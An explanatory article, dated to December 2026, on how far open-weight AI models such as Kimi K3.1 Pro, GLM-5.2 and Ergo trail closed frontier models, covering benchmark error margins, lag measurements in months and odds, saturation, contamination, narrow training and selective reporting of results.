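# Where open-weight AI models trail the frontier despite matching benchmark scores

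## Open-weight models, frontier models and benchmark scores

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest language models have trillions of them. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own or rented hardware, train it further on new data, and keep using it indefinitely. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls or approves. People can use it only through the developer's products or an API, which lets other software send the model inputs and receive its outputs. The developer can monitor that traffic, refuse some of it, and change or withdraw the model.

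The best open-weight models now score about as well as the best closed ones on many well-known tests, but far below them on some others.

### Why "open-weight" does not mean "open source"

Companies and journalists often call downloadable models "open source", a term borrowed from software. Open-source software comes with its source code, the text a programmer would edit to change it. A model's weights are the product of training and reveal little about the training data and code.

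The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the model's parameters, the code that trained the model, the code that built the dataset, and all the training data that it can legally share. Where the law forbids sharing, as with medical records, a detailed description of the data is enough. Volunteers who tested the definition found that a few research models met it, including Pythia and OLMo, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the account of training data that the definition requires.

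Users can run and customise an open-weight model, but they cannot fully inspect or reproduce it, according to Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI*. Whether a model is open-weight or closed, outsiders usually cannot search its training data to check whether it included the test questions.

Licences vary too. DeepSeek releases its V4.1-Flash model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Moonshot AI and Z.ai each wrote their own licence for their current models. Z.ai's allows commercial use, but a company with yearly revenue above $10 billion must pass a safety review before offering the model as a service, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. All of these models are open-weight because anyone can download their parameters.

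### The leading models in December 2026

The frontier is the set of best publicly available models at a given date. This excludes models that laboratories have built but not released, which may be stronger. In December 2026 the frontier models are closed: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November, and Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's launch shows how much control a closed developer has over access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

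Four open-weight models recur in current comparisons. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot first offered the model through its own products in October and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model files, in early November. Z.ai, also Chinese, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for two weeks. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and Z.ai wanted to add protections first.

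A third Chinese company, DeepSeek, makes the V4 family. Its newest member at the September launch was V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek (2026) judged better than the older flagship, V4-Pro. DeepSeek began sending V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash while a larger V4.1-Pro was still to come. Anyone who had already downloaded V4-Pro could keep using it, which users of a retired closed model cannot do. The newest of the four is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, which is the strongest open-weight model from a US company.

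Anyone can download these models, but not everyone can run them at home. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many people therefore use open-weight models through hosting companies, which may run the same weights in different ways.

### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Headline benchmarks are the well-known public ones whose scores developers quote when they release a model. A score depends on several choices as well as on the model itself.

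The tester must first decide how to present the tasks to the model. For a written question, a prompt is nearly enough. For a task that needs many steps, such as repairing a program, the tester needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its memory. The harness might pass the model's commands to a computer and return the output, shorten the record when it grows too long, and stop the attempt when time runs out. A model can fail because it could not solve the problem, or because the harness cut it off or handled its commands badly.

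The tester also chooses how many attempts a model gets at each task. Most models produce somewhat different output each time, so a model may fail a task it solved before. The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, often averaged over several runs. Some testers instead count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which yields a higher score. A model that solves a task half the time has about a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts.

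A grader then marks the output. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the model's letter with the correct one. For code, it runs tests. For an essay or a business document, human experts or another AI model may score the work against a rubric or pick the better of two answers. Repeated pairwise comparisons produce an Elo rating, the relative scale used to rank chess players, rather than a percentage score.

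When each answer is marked right or wrong, a benchmark score is the proportion p of n questions that the model gets right. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. A score of 90% on 198 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. On 30 questions the margin is about 11 points, though the formula is crude for scores this close to 100%. Repeating the same questions averages out the model's own variation, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few questions.

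When two models are compared, each score has such an error. If both score near 90% on the 198 questions, a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance, though comparing their answers question by question can often detect a smaller difference. Below, "parity" means that scores are equal within the margin of error.

The error bar does not cover differences between testers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% for the model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Amazon's own run of the model scored 63.3%. The two companies' figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differ by only 0.1 points. The 2.4-point gap may be due to chance, the harness or the settings, but it is larger than many of the leads that developers announce. Tests of closed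 models may also measure more than the model itself. Mozilla notes that one widely used index scored Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks.

### Common kinds of test

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard for skilled people from other fields, even with a search engine, and guessing scores 25%. AIME-style tests use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition with two 15-problem papers a year, so each year supplies only 30 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is automatic.

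SWE-bench Verified tests how well a model repairs real code. It has 500 problems that users reported in public Python projects, and engineers checked each one for fairness. The model receives the project's code and the report, writes a change, and passes if the project's tests then succeed.

All three became standard benchmarks to report when releasing a model, but they are now dated. None is among the twelve tests in Amazon's December comparison, which consists mostly of longer tasks for agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps.

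A composite index combines many tests into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, fits a statistical model that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, which puts models on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests models independently, averages results on a chosen set of evaluations in knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent work. That set changes between versions, as Raschka (2026) points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, so a score of 60 in one version may not be equivalent to a 60 in the next. For comparisons over time, Raschka uses a separate Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, on which Fable 5.2 scored 368 in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Ergo 323. A composite depends less on the quirks of any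 single test, but it can hide a large weakness in one ability behind strength in the others.

### The claim and its two parts

A common view is that open-weight models match or nearly match frontier models on headline benchmarks but trail them on abilities those benchmarks do not measure.

Developers of open-weight models themselves claim parity with closed models. Moonshot writes that K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" across coding, agentic and knowledge tests. Amazon's comparison offers some support for both assertions. The selected scores below (higher is better) compare three open-weight models with two recent closed ones and GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation.

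| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (public, professional work) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, coding) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 13.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public, coding) | 29.3 | 31.5 | 30.2 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 9.3 |
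| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public, science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own, unpublished) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 9.7 | 72.6 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Fable 5.2 by 2.7 points on DeepSWE, which would be within the margin of error on a test of a few hundred tasks. On Ultra Long Horizon it trails by 59.5 points, a gap too large for any plausible margin of error to explain. Amazon built Ultra Long Horizon from work in its own businesses and kept the data out of training. Ergo's lead over Kimi on this test deserves some caution, because outsiders cannot inspect the tasks and a company's internal tests may suit its own model. Ergo also trails the closed models, and that result is harder to attribute to self-interest because it counts against the product Amazon was launching.

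The open-weight models also trail by 30 points or more on two public tests, FrontierSWE v2 and Terminal-Bench Science, so their large gaps are not limited to private tests. Closed models can also score much lower on one test than on another. GPT-5.5 drops from 69.2 on DeepSWE to 7.3 on Ultra Long Horizon, where Kimi scores higher. In this respect the open-weight models resemble closed models from some months earlier, and their weakness on the hardest tasks may be ordinary lag that DeepSWE is too coarse to detect.

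The claim that open-weight models trail on unmeasured abilities therefore needs checking one ability at a time. The gap varies with what is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects findings that put the delay at about four months on its general index and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Comparisons of the same ability can also differ. Mozilla listed professional knowledge work as an area where closed models keep an edge, because Fable 5 led the open-weight Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on version 2 of the GDPval-AA test. In Amazon's comparison, which used version 1.0 and newer models, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 89.0 and Fable 5.2 scored 84.4.

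## Measuring the gap in months, points and odds

Testers measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in three main ways: the difference in scores, the ratio of two models' odds of success, and the lag in time. Open-weight models trail by 59.5 points on Amazon's Ultra Long Horizon test and by four months on Epoch AI's general index, but neither figure converts into the other.

### Score differences and odds

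The simplest way to compare two models is to subtract one's percentage score from the other's, but a five-point difference means more near the top of the scale than in the middle. A model that solves 95% of tasks fails half as often as one that solves 90%, while a model that solves 55% fails only 10% less often than one that solves 50%.

The same five-point gap is a larger difference in odds near the top of the scale than in the middle. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, or p/(1 − p). A score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 and a score of 95% to odds of 19, so the stronger model's odds are 2.1 times as high. With scores of 50% and 55%, they are only 1.22 times as high.

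The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reports overall ability on a scale of this kind. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so the gap in points is 400 × log₁₀ of the odds ratio. Raising the success rate from 90% to 95% is worth about 130 points, while raising it from 50% to 55% is worth about 35.

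CAISI gets these figures from item response theory, a statistical method developed for testing people. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so the odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so that ratio is the same on every task. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

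In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 61% chance. If V4 Pro has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 51 percentage points on the harder task and 9 on the easier one.

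The formula assumes that a single number describes a model's ability on every task. It gives Opus 4.6 about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving any task, yet V4 Pro scored slightly higher on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored well below Opus 4.6, with 44% against 60%. The 199-point gap averages these results, so it doesn't accurately describe the difference between the models in either mathematics or rewriting programs.

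### Lag in time

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the date a closed model first scored at least as high and the open-weight model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures this lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 when it came out in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag applies only to a score of 51, and it was still unknown how long open-weight models would take to reach 60.

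The lag also depends on which dates are compared. Raschka measured lags on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score as high, when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag is 52 days if counted to Kimi's launch, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, dated to 23 October. The 52-day figure suits questions about what Moonshot could build, and the 64-day figure suits questions about what anyone could download. The 93-day figure shows how old the best open-weight performance was on 3 December.

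Amazon's Ergo was 175 days (about six months) behind the closed frontier when it came out on 1 December. It scores only 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, but its lag was 84 days longer on 3 December. The closed frontier rises in steps, as new leading models come out. Fable 5 passed Ergo's score in June, but no closed model reached Kimi's until Fable 5.1 in September. An open-weight model that scores just above a leading closed model can therefore look months closer to the frontier than one that scores just below it.

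### The threshold-crossing study

A lag from one index depends heavily on where one model happens to land. Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, combined about 110 measurements from many tests. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose benchmarks with good results for both open-weight and closed models over a long period. They settled on 17, of which 9 were public and 8 private, meaning that outsiders could not download the questions.
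2. Set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually one every five percentage points.
3. Start a clock when the first closed model reaches a threshold and stop it when the first open-weight model does.
4. Discard the measurement if the benchmark had left out a major model that would probably have changed the gap significantly. Count the same pair of models only once per benchmark.
5. Plot each remaining gap at the open-weight model's release date, and draw one smoothed trend for public benchmarks and another for private ones.

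OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later.

That gap could be assigned to either date. The backward-looking reading assigns it to January 2025 and measures how far back one must go to find closed models as good as today's open-weight ones. The forward-looking reading assigns it to September 2024 and measures how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed ones. The forward-looking reading is often more useful, but nobody can yet calculate it for recent models. Open-weight models have not yet matched many of the recent closed ones, and an average over those they have matched would include only the gaps that closed quickly. Ihle and colleagues therefore use the backward-looking reading.

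Their definition tends to give longer lags than D − T does, because a strong new open-weight model can cross several thresholds at once, and closed models may have crossed the lower ones much earlier. When a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could have a gap of ten months, Ihle answered that the model itself was less far behind than that, but it had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months, which the method also counts.

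As of May 2026, Ihle and colleagues found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. This may be because developers train more directly for public tests, but the two groups also contain different kinds of task. For instance, all three of the study's "reasoning" benchmarks are private. The researchers say they have too little data to draw conclusions about categories.

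The method is also subject to the winner's curse. Scores vary by chance, so the first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored above its true ability. Suppose the threshold is 60% and several models have a true ability of 58%, with a standard error of two points. Each has about a 16% chance of scoring 60% or more. If testers run two such models, the chance that at least one crosses is 29%, and with five it is 58%. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early, which makes the gap look longer.

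The scores vary in quality, and those from 2023 and 2024 are the weakest. About 70% of the scores for GSM8K, an older test of school mathematics, came from developers' own reports. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, every open-weight model credited as first to cross a threshold had a self-reported score. Other scores are more reliable because Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself, and Ihle ran every model on WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

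Some of the "private" tests were partly exposed to closed laboratories. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps questions for its abstract-reasoning tests off the web, but sends them to closed models through the developers' own APIs. If either exposure raised closed models' scores, those models would have crossed thresholds too early, making the gap on private tests look too long. Faults at the companies that host open-weight models could also exaggerate the gap. The authors nevertheless suspect, though they call it speculation, that the gap in real work is wider than 8 to 10 months, because developers train on the sorts of task that appear in benchmarks, public or private.

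### Epoch AI's index and what counts as catching up

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap had closed at one point, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. It reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

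Epoch AI next estimated the gap for January to May 2026 at four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The extra month is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because four months lies within the 2025 interval and Epoch AI had changed its method. It averaged the lag over levels of ability in 2025 and over days in 2026. Averaging over days includes the time between open-weight releases, when the lag grows by a day each day.

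Both estimates count an open-weight model as having caught up even if it scores slightly lower, as long as the difference could be due to chance. To test this in 2026, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the estimated gap grew from four months to six.

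That range of four to six months agrees with the public-benchmark result from Ihle and colleagues, but the two are not independent, because almost all the data in their study came from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Epoch AI warns that its index may understate the gap because it relies on public benchmarks.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

Evidence on the trend is mixed. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) compared models on WeirdML going back to GPT-4. Open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, and none had caught up with o1-preview eleven months after its release, suggesting that the gap was not shrinking. The post calls its conclusions tentative, and WeirdML may be an unusual case. In 2026, Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, listed WeirdML among a few tests on which open-weight models were very far behind, while they did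 unexpectedly well on countless others. However, the larger study by Ihle and colleagues found much the same trend on public and private benchmarks. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

By contrast, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, wrote that the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and that a straight line through the data would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take this forecast seriously, and repeated the analysis on 18 Artificial Analysis metrics. Their average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other metrics had grown moderately. On 3 December itself, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on the related Progress Index.

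A model's lag on an average score can differ from the average of its lags on each ability. Suppose closed models gain five points a month in coding and one point a month in knowledge, and an open-weight model is level in coding but ten months behind in knowledge. Its average lag is five months. But its average score is only five points lower, and the closed models' average score rises three points a month, so on that measure it is less than two months behind. The second figure is smaller because the lag on an average score gives more weight to abilities where scores are rising fast, in this case coding.

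*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects to using one set of tests for all periods, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. It divides the history of language models into three eras, chooses tests for each, and measures how long open-weight models took to match each era's first leading closed model. For models that reason at length before answering, this took 8.5 months. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The paper concludes that the time halves with each era.

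Three eras is a small sample, and the researchers chose the tests partly by what they call personal taste. Their forward-looking measure also shows only how soon users could download something as good as Opus 4.5, and closed models had improved again by then. Because developers now release models more often, open-weight models could match each closed model sooner and still be several releases behind.

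### One model with several lags

Different testers can reach very different estimates of how far the same model trails the frontier. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is a good example because several testers examined it, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Tester or analysis | What it measured | Comparable closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
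|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Separate cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability, from 15 benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Four tests of agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

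Z.ai's description implies an even shorter lag, because the company placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding when Opus 4.7 was two months old. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The figures in the table can all be correct, because each measures the lag on a particular set of tasks, and a model can be four months behind on short tasks and seven on long ones. Closed models also improve at different speeds in different areas, so equal differences in ability can produce unequal lags. The testers also use different rules: Artificial Analysis counts from the first closed model with at least the same score, while CAISI and AISI name a closed model of similar ability, which leaves some room for judgement.

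Estimates vary more for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index, and DeepSeek's results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI puts it about 8 months behind on its own tests, some of which are unpublished. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick them because V4 Pro did badly on them. Open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

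### Closed models that nobody outside can use

None of these estimates includes unreleased closed models. They measure the gap from the date the public gets access to a model, which can be long after its developer finished training it. Cloutier and colleagues put this delay at 218 days for GPT-4 and 114 days for Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure assumes that training of the underlying model, Mythos, ended in mid-February 2026.

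Developers of open-weight models also take time between training and release, so the effect depends on the difference between the two delays. If a closed developer waited 114 days and an open-weight developer 30, a lag of 64 days between releases would mean 148 days between the ends of training. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, and a lag measured between releases leaves those models out.

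## How equal scores can hide unequal ability

In July 2026 CAISI published test results in which GLM-5.2 tied Claude Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks and scored well below it on others. The table gives the percentage scores on the non-cybersecurity benchmarks. The figure after each ± is one standard error, so the 95% margin is about twice as wide.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
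| GPQA Diamond (public, science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public, school mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| SMT 2025 (public, school mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 |
| PUMaC 2024 (public, school mathematics) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 96.4 ± 1.3 |
| FrontierScience (public, olympiad science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
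| SWE-bench Verified (public, code repair) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| PortBench (unpublished, rewriting programs) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |

For PortBench, CAISI runs hidden tests on each rewritten program and reports the highest share that it passed.

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 score within the margin of error on the first five tests. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench, where it trails GPT-5.5 by 36. Several mechanisms could produce this pattern, and each would lead to gaps in different places.

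### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. If saturation explains the ties, models of very different ability should score about the same on easy tests and further apart on harder ones, whether or not the harder tests are public.

All five models in CAISI's comparison scored between 95% and 100% on all three mathematics tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had rated far below GPT-5.5 overall, got the same score as Opus 4.8 on two of them. V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, by only 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond but by 36 points on PortBench.

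A tie near the ceiling can also hide a substantial difference in odds. Opus 4.8's odds of success on SWE-bench Verified were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's. If the same ratio held on GPQA Diamond, and GLM-5.2's true score were 91.4%, Opus 4.8 would score about 96%. That gap of less than 5 points is within the margin of error on the difference between the two models, which is about 5.5 points, so the tie is compatible with a difference in odds as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified.

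GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 5 points on FrontierScience, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Saturation does not explain this result, because all the scores lie between 73% and 83%, leaving plenty of room for better models to score higher. The two models may be close in this kind of science, or the test may have too few questions to show the difference.

Tests also go out of date, because developers raise their scores on a benchmark until it saturates. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, therefore chose separate tests for each era of models. Their results show how misleading an old test can be. For models from before the reasoning era, they used GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programs), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), and set the best result on each to 100. DeepSeek V3 averaged 94.1 when it came out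 in December 2024, almost level with GPT-4o at 95.5. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, three months earlier. On the harder tests they chose for reasoning models, open-weight models began 12.1 points behind.

### Contamination

A model may also score well because its training data included the test questions, or close copies, and it can recall the answers. Such a model should do worse on new questions of the same type and difficulty. Developers of both open-weight and closed models train on text from the web, so this contamination can raise the scores of both. It hides a gap between them only if it raises the open-weight scores more.

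Comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 doesn't support the idea that contamination raised GLM-5.2's public scores, even though GLM-5.2 did poorly on PortBench, which CAISI calls uncontaminated. If the share of tests passed is treated as a success rate, Opus 4.8's odds of success were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both PortBench and the public SWE-bench Verified. The gap is 19 points on PortBench and 12 on SWE-bench Verified mainly because PortBench scores lie nearer the middle of the scale. The PortBench ratio is imprecise, though, and could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.5.

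Comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 gives a different answer. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 5 times on PortBench, which is unpublished. Contamination may have inflated GLM-5.2's public score. However, Opus 4.8 shows a similar pattern, beating GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and losing to it by 17 on PortBench. Either SWE-bench Verified overstates the ability of both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, or GPT-5.5 is unusually good at rewriting programs.

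More generally, the 17-benchmark study *How far behind are open models?* measured a longer lag on private tests than on public ones. Contamination would produce this difference, but so could other causes that don't involve leaked questions.

### Training on similar tasks

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the behaviour that led to success is strengthened. The tasks are set in environments, which are simulated workplaces with an automatic check on the result. To prepare a model for SWE-bench Verified, for example, a developer could take thousands of other software projects, pair each with a bug report, and reward the model when the project's tests pass.

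A model that trains on tasks in a benchmark's format gains a real skill, but the skill may be narrow. The model should do less well on work that is organised differently. It should do well on any test in the same format, so keeping the questions private doesn't guard against this kind of preparation.

Cloutier and colleagues say developers can easily raise public scores by building environments that closely mimic the benchmark's tasks. They give this as one reason Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their set of agent tests even though their own staff still preferred Fable for daily work. Another reason they give is that Anthropic had built better software around its model, so the staff's preference does not measure the model alone.

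The testing company Vals AI keeps most of its questions private and runs every model in the same harness for a given test, so its results help to separate narrow training from contamination. Gradient's *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026) compares K3's results with those of closed models. K3 ranked third of 76 models at building web applications from scratch. It scored 71.6% at extracting answers from 200-page credit agreements, against 71.8% for Fable 5, but its 44.2% on legal research was 11 points behind Claude Opus 5.

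K3's near-tie on the private credit-agreement test shows that keeping questions secret does not by itself create a gap. Gradient thinks the kind of work matters more. Programs can check code and extracted facts, so these tasks suit reinforcement learning, but legal research takes expert judgement, which closed developers pay specialists to supply. Gradient invests in AI companies and had predicted this outcome three weeks earlier, so it had some interest in finding it.

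Ordinary lag can also explain the legal result. Opus 5 came out eight days after K3. Among the older closed models that Moonshot AI lists for the same test, K3 scored slightly above Opus 4.8 (43.8%) and well above GPT-5.5 (40.4%), but below Fable 5 (49.5%), which had been out for 37 days. K3's 11-point deficit to the newest closed model thus amounted to a lag of about five weeks. K3 also had the highest score of the six models on Harvey Lab-AA, another legal test, so it does not seem weak at legal work in general.

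### Choosing which tests to publish

Developers decide which results to announce at launch. If they leave out tests a model does badly on, the model will look worse on tests that other people choose.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which announced the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, listed 35 results: 8 in coding, 12 in agent work, 3 in reasoning and knowledge, and 12 in vision. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

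Vision and agent work made up 24 of the 35 results. Scaling01 noted that the list included nothing on long inputs, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and no serious test of mathematics. Scaling01 also noted that it didn't show how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) K3 used to reach its answers. Outside testers soon examined K3 in some of the missing areas. Early results from Epoch AI put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on the research-level mathematics of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading closed models at attacking software.

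Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, published later, added results in some of the missing areas. K3 scored 74.7% on AA-LCR, a test of long inputs. This was the highest score of the six listed models, so leaving that test out had not hidden a weakness. On CritPt, which tests research-level physics, K3 scored 23.4%, below Fable 5 (28.6%), GPT-5.6 Sol (32.3%) and the older GPT-5.5 (27.1%). The launch list therefore made K3 look somewhat stronger than a broader list would have, but Moonshot did not simply drop every test that K3 would lose.

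Scores also depend on how a developer runs the published tests. Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and reported 88.3%, while Vals, using the same harness for every model, measured 80.9%. On DeepSWE, K3 scored almost the same in Moonshot's harness (67.5%) as in a standard one (67.3%). A rival's reported score can also change. At launch, Moonshot listed Fable 5 at 84.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the later model card lists 88.0%, which cuts K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3.

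Some of K3's leads may reflect Fable 5's safeguards rather than K3's ability. When those safeguards block a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Moonshot AI ran SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, on which K3 scored 42% and Fable 5 scored 35%. Opus 4.8 stepped in on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot AI acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Users of the public version of Fable 5 would face the same substitutions, so the result is a fair guide to the product they would get, although it is a poor measure of the underlying model.

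### Averages that hide a weak area

Averaging test scores can mislead even when the results are complete and honest. GLM-5.2 averages 82.1% over the seven tests in CAISI's table, and Opus 4.8 averages 86.9%. The average gap is less than 5 points, despite a 19-point gap on PortBench, partly because three of the seven tests are mathematics tests that both models have almost mastered. Adding more such tests would shrink the average gap further.

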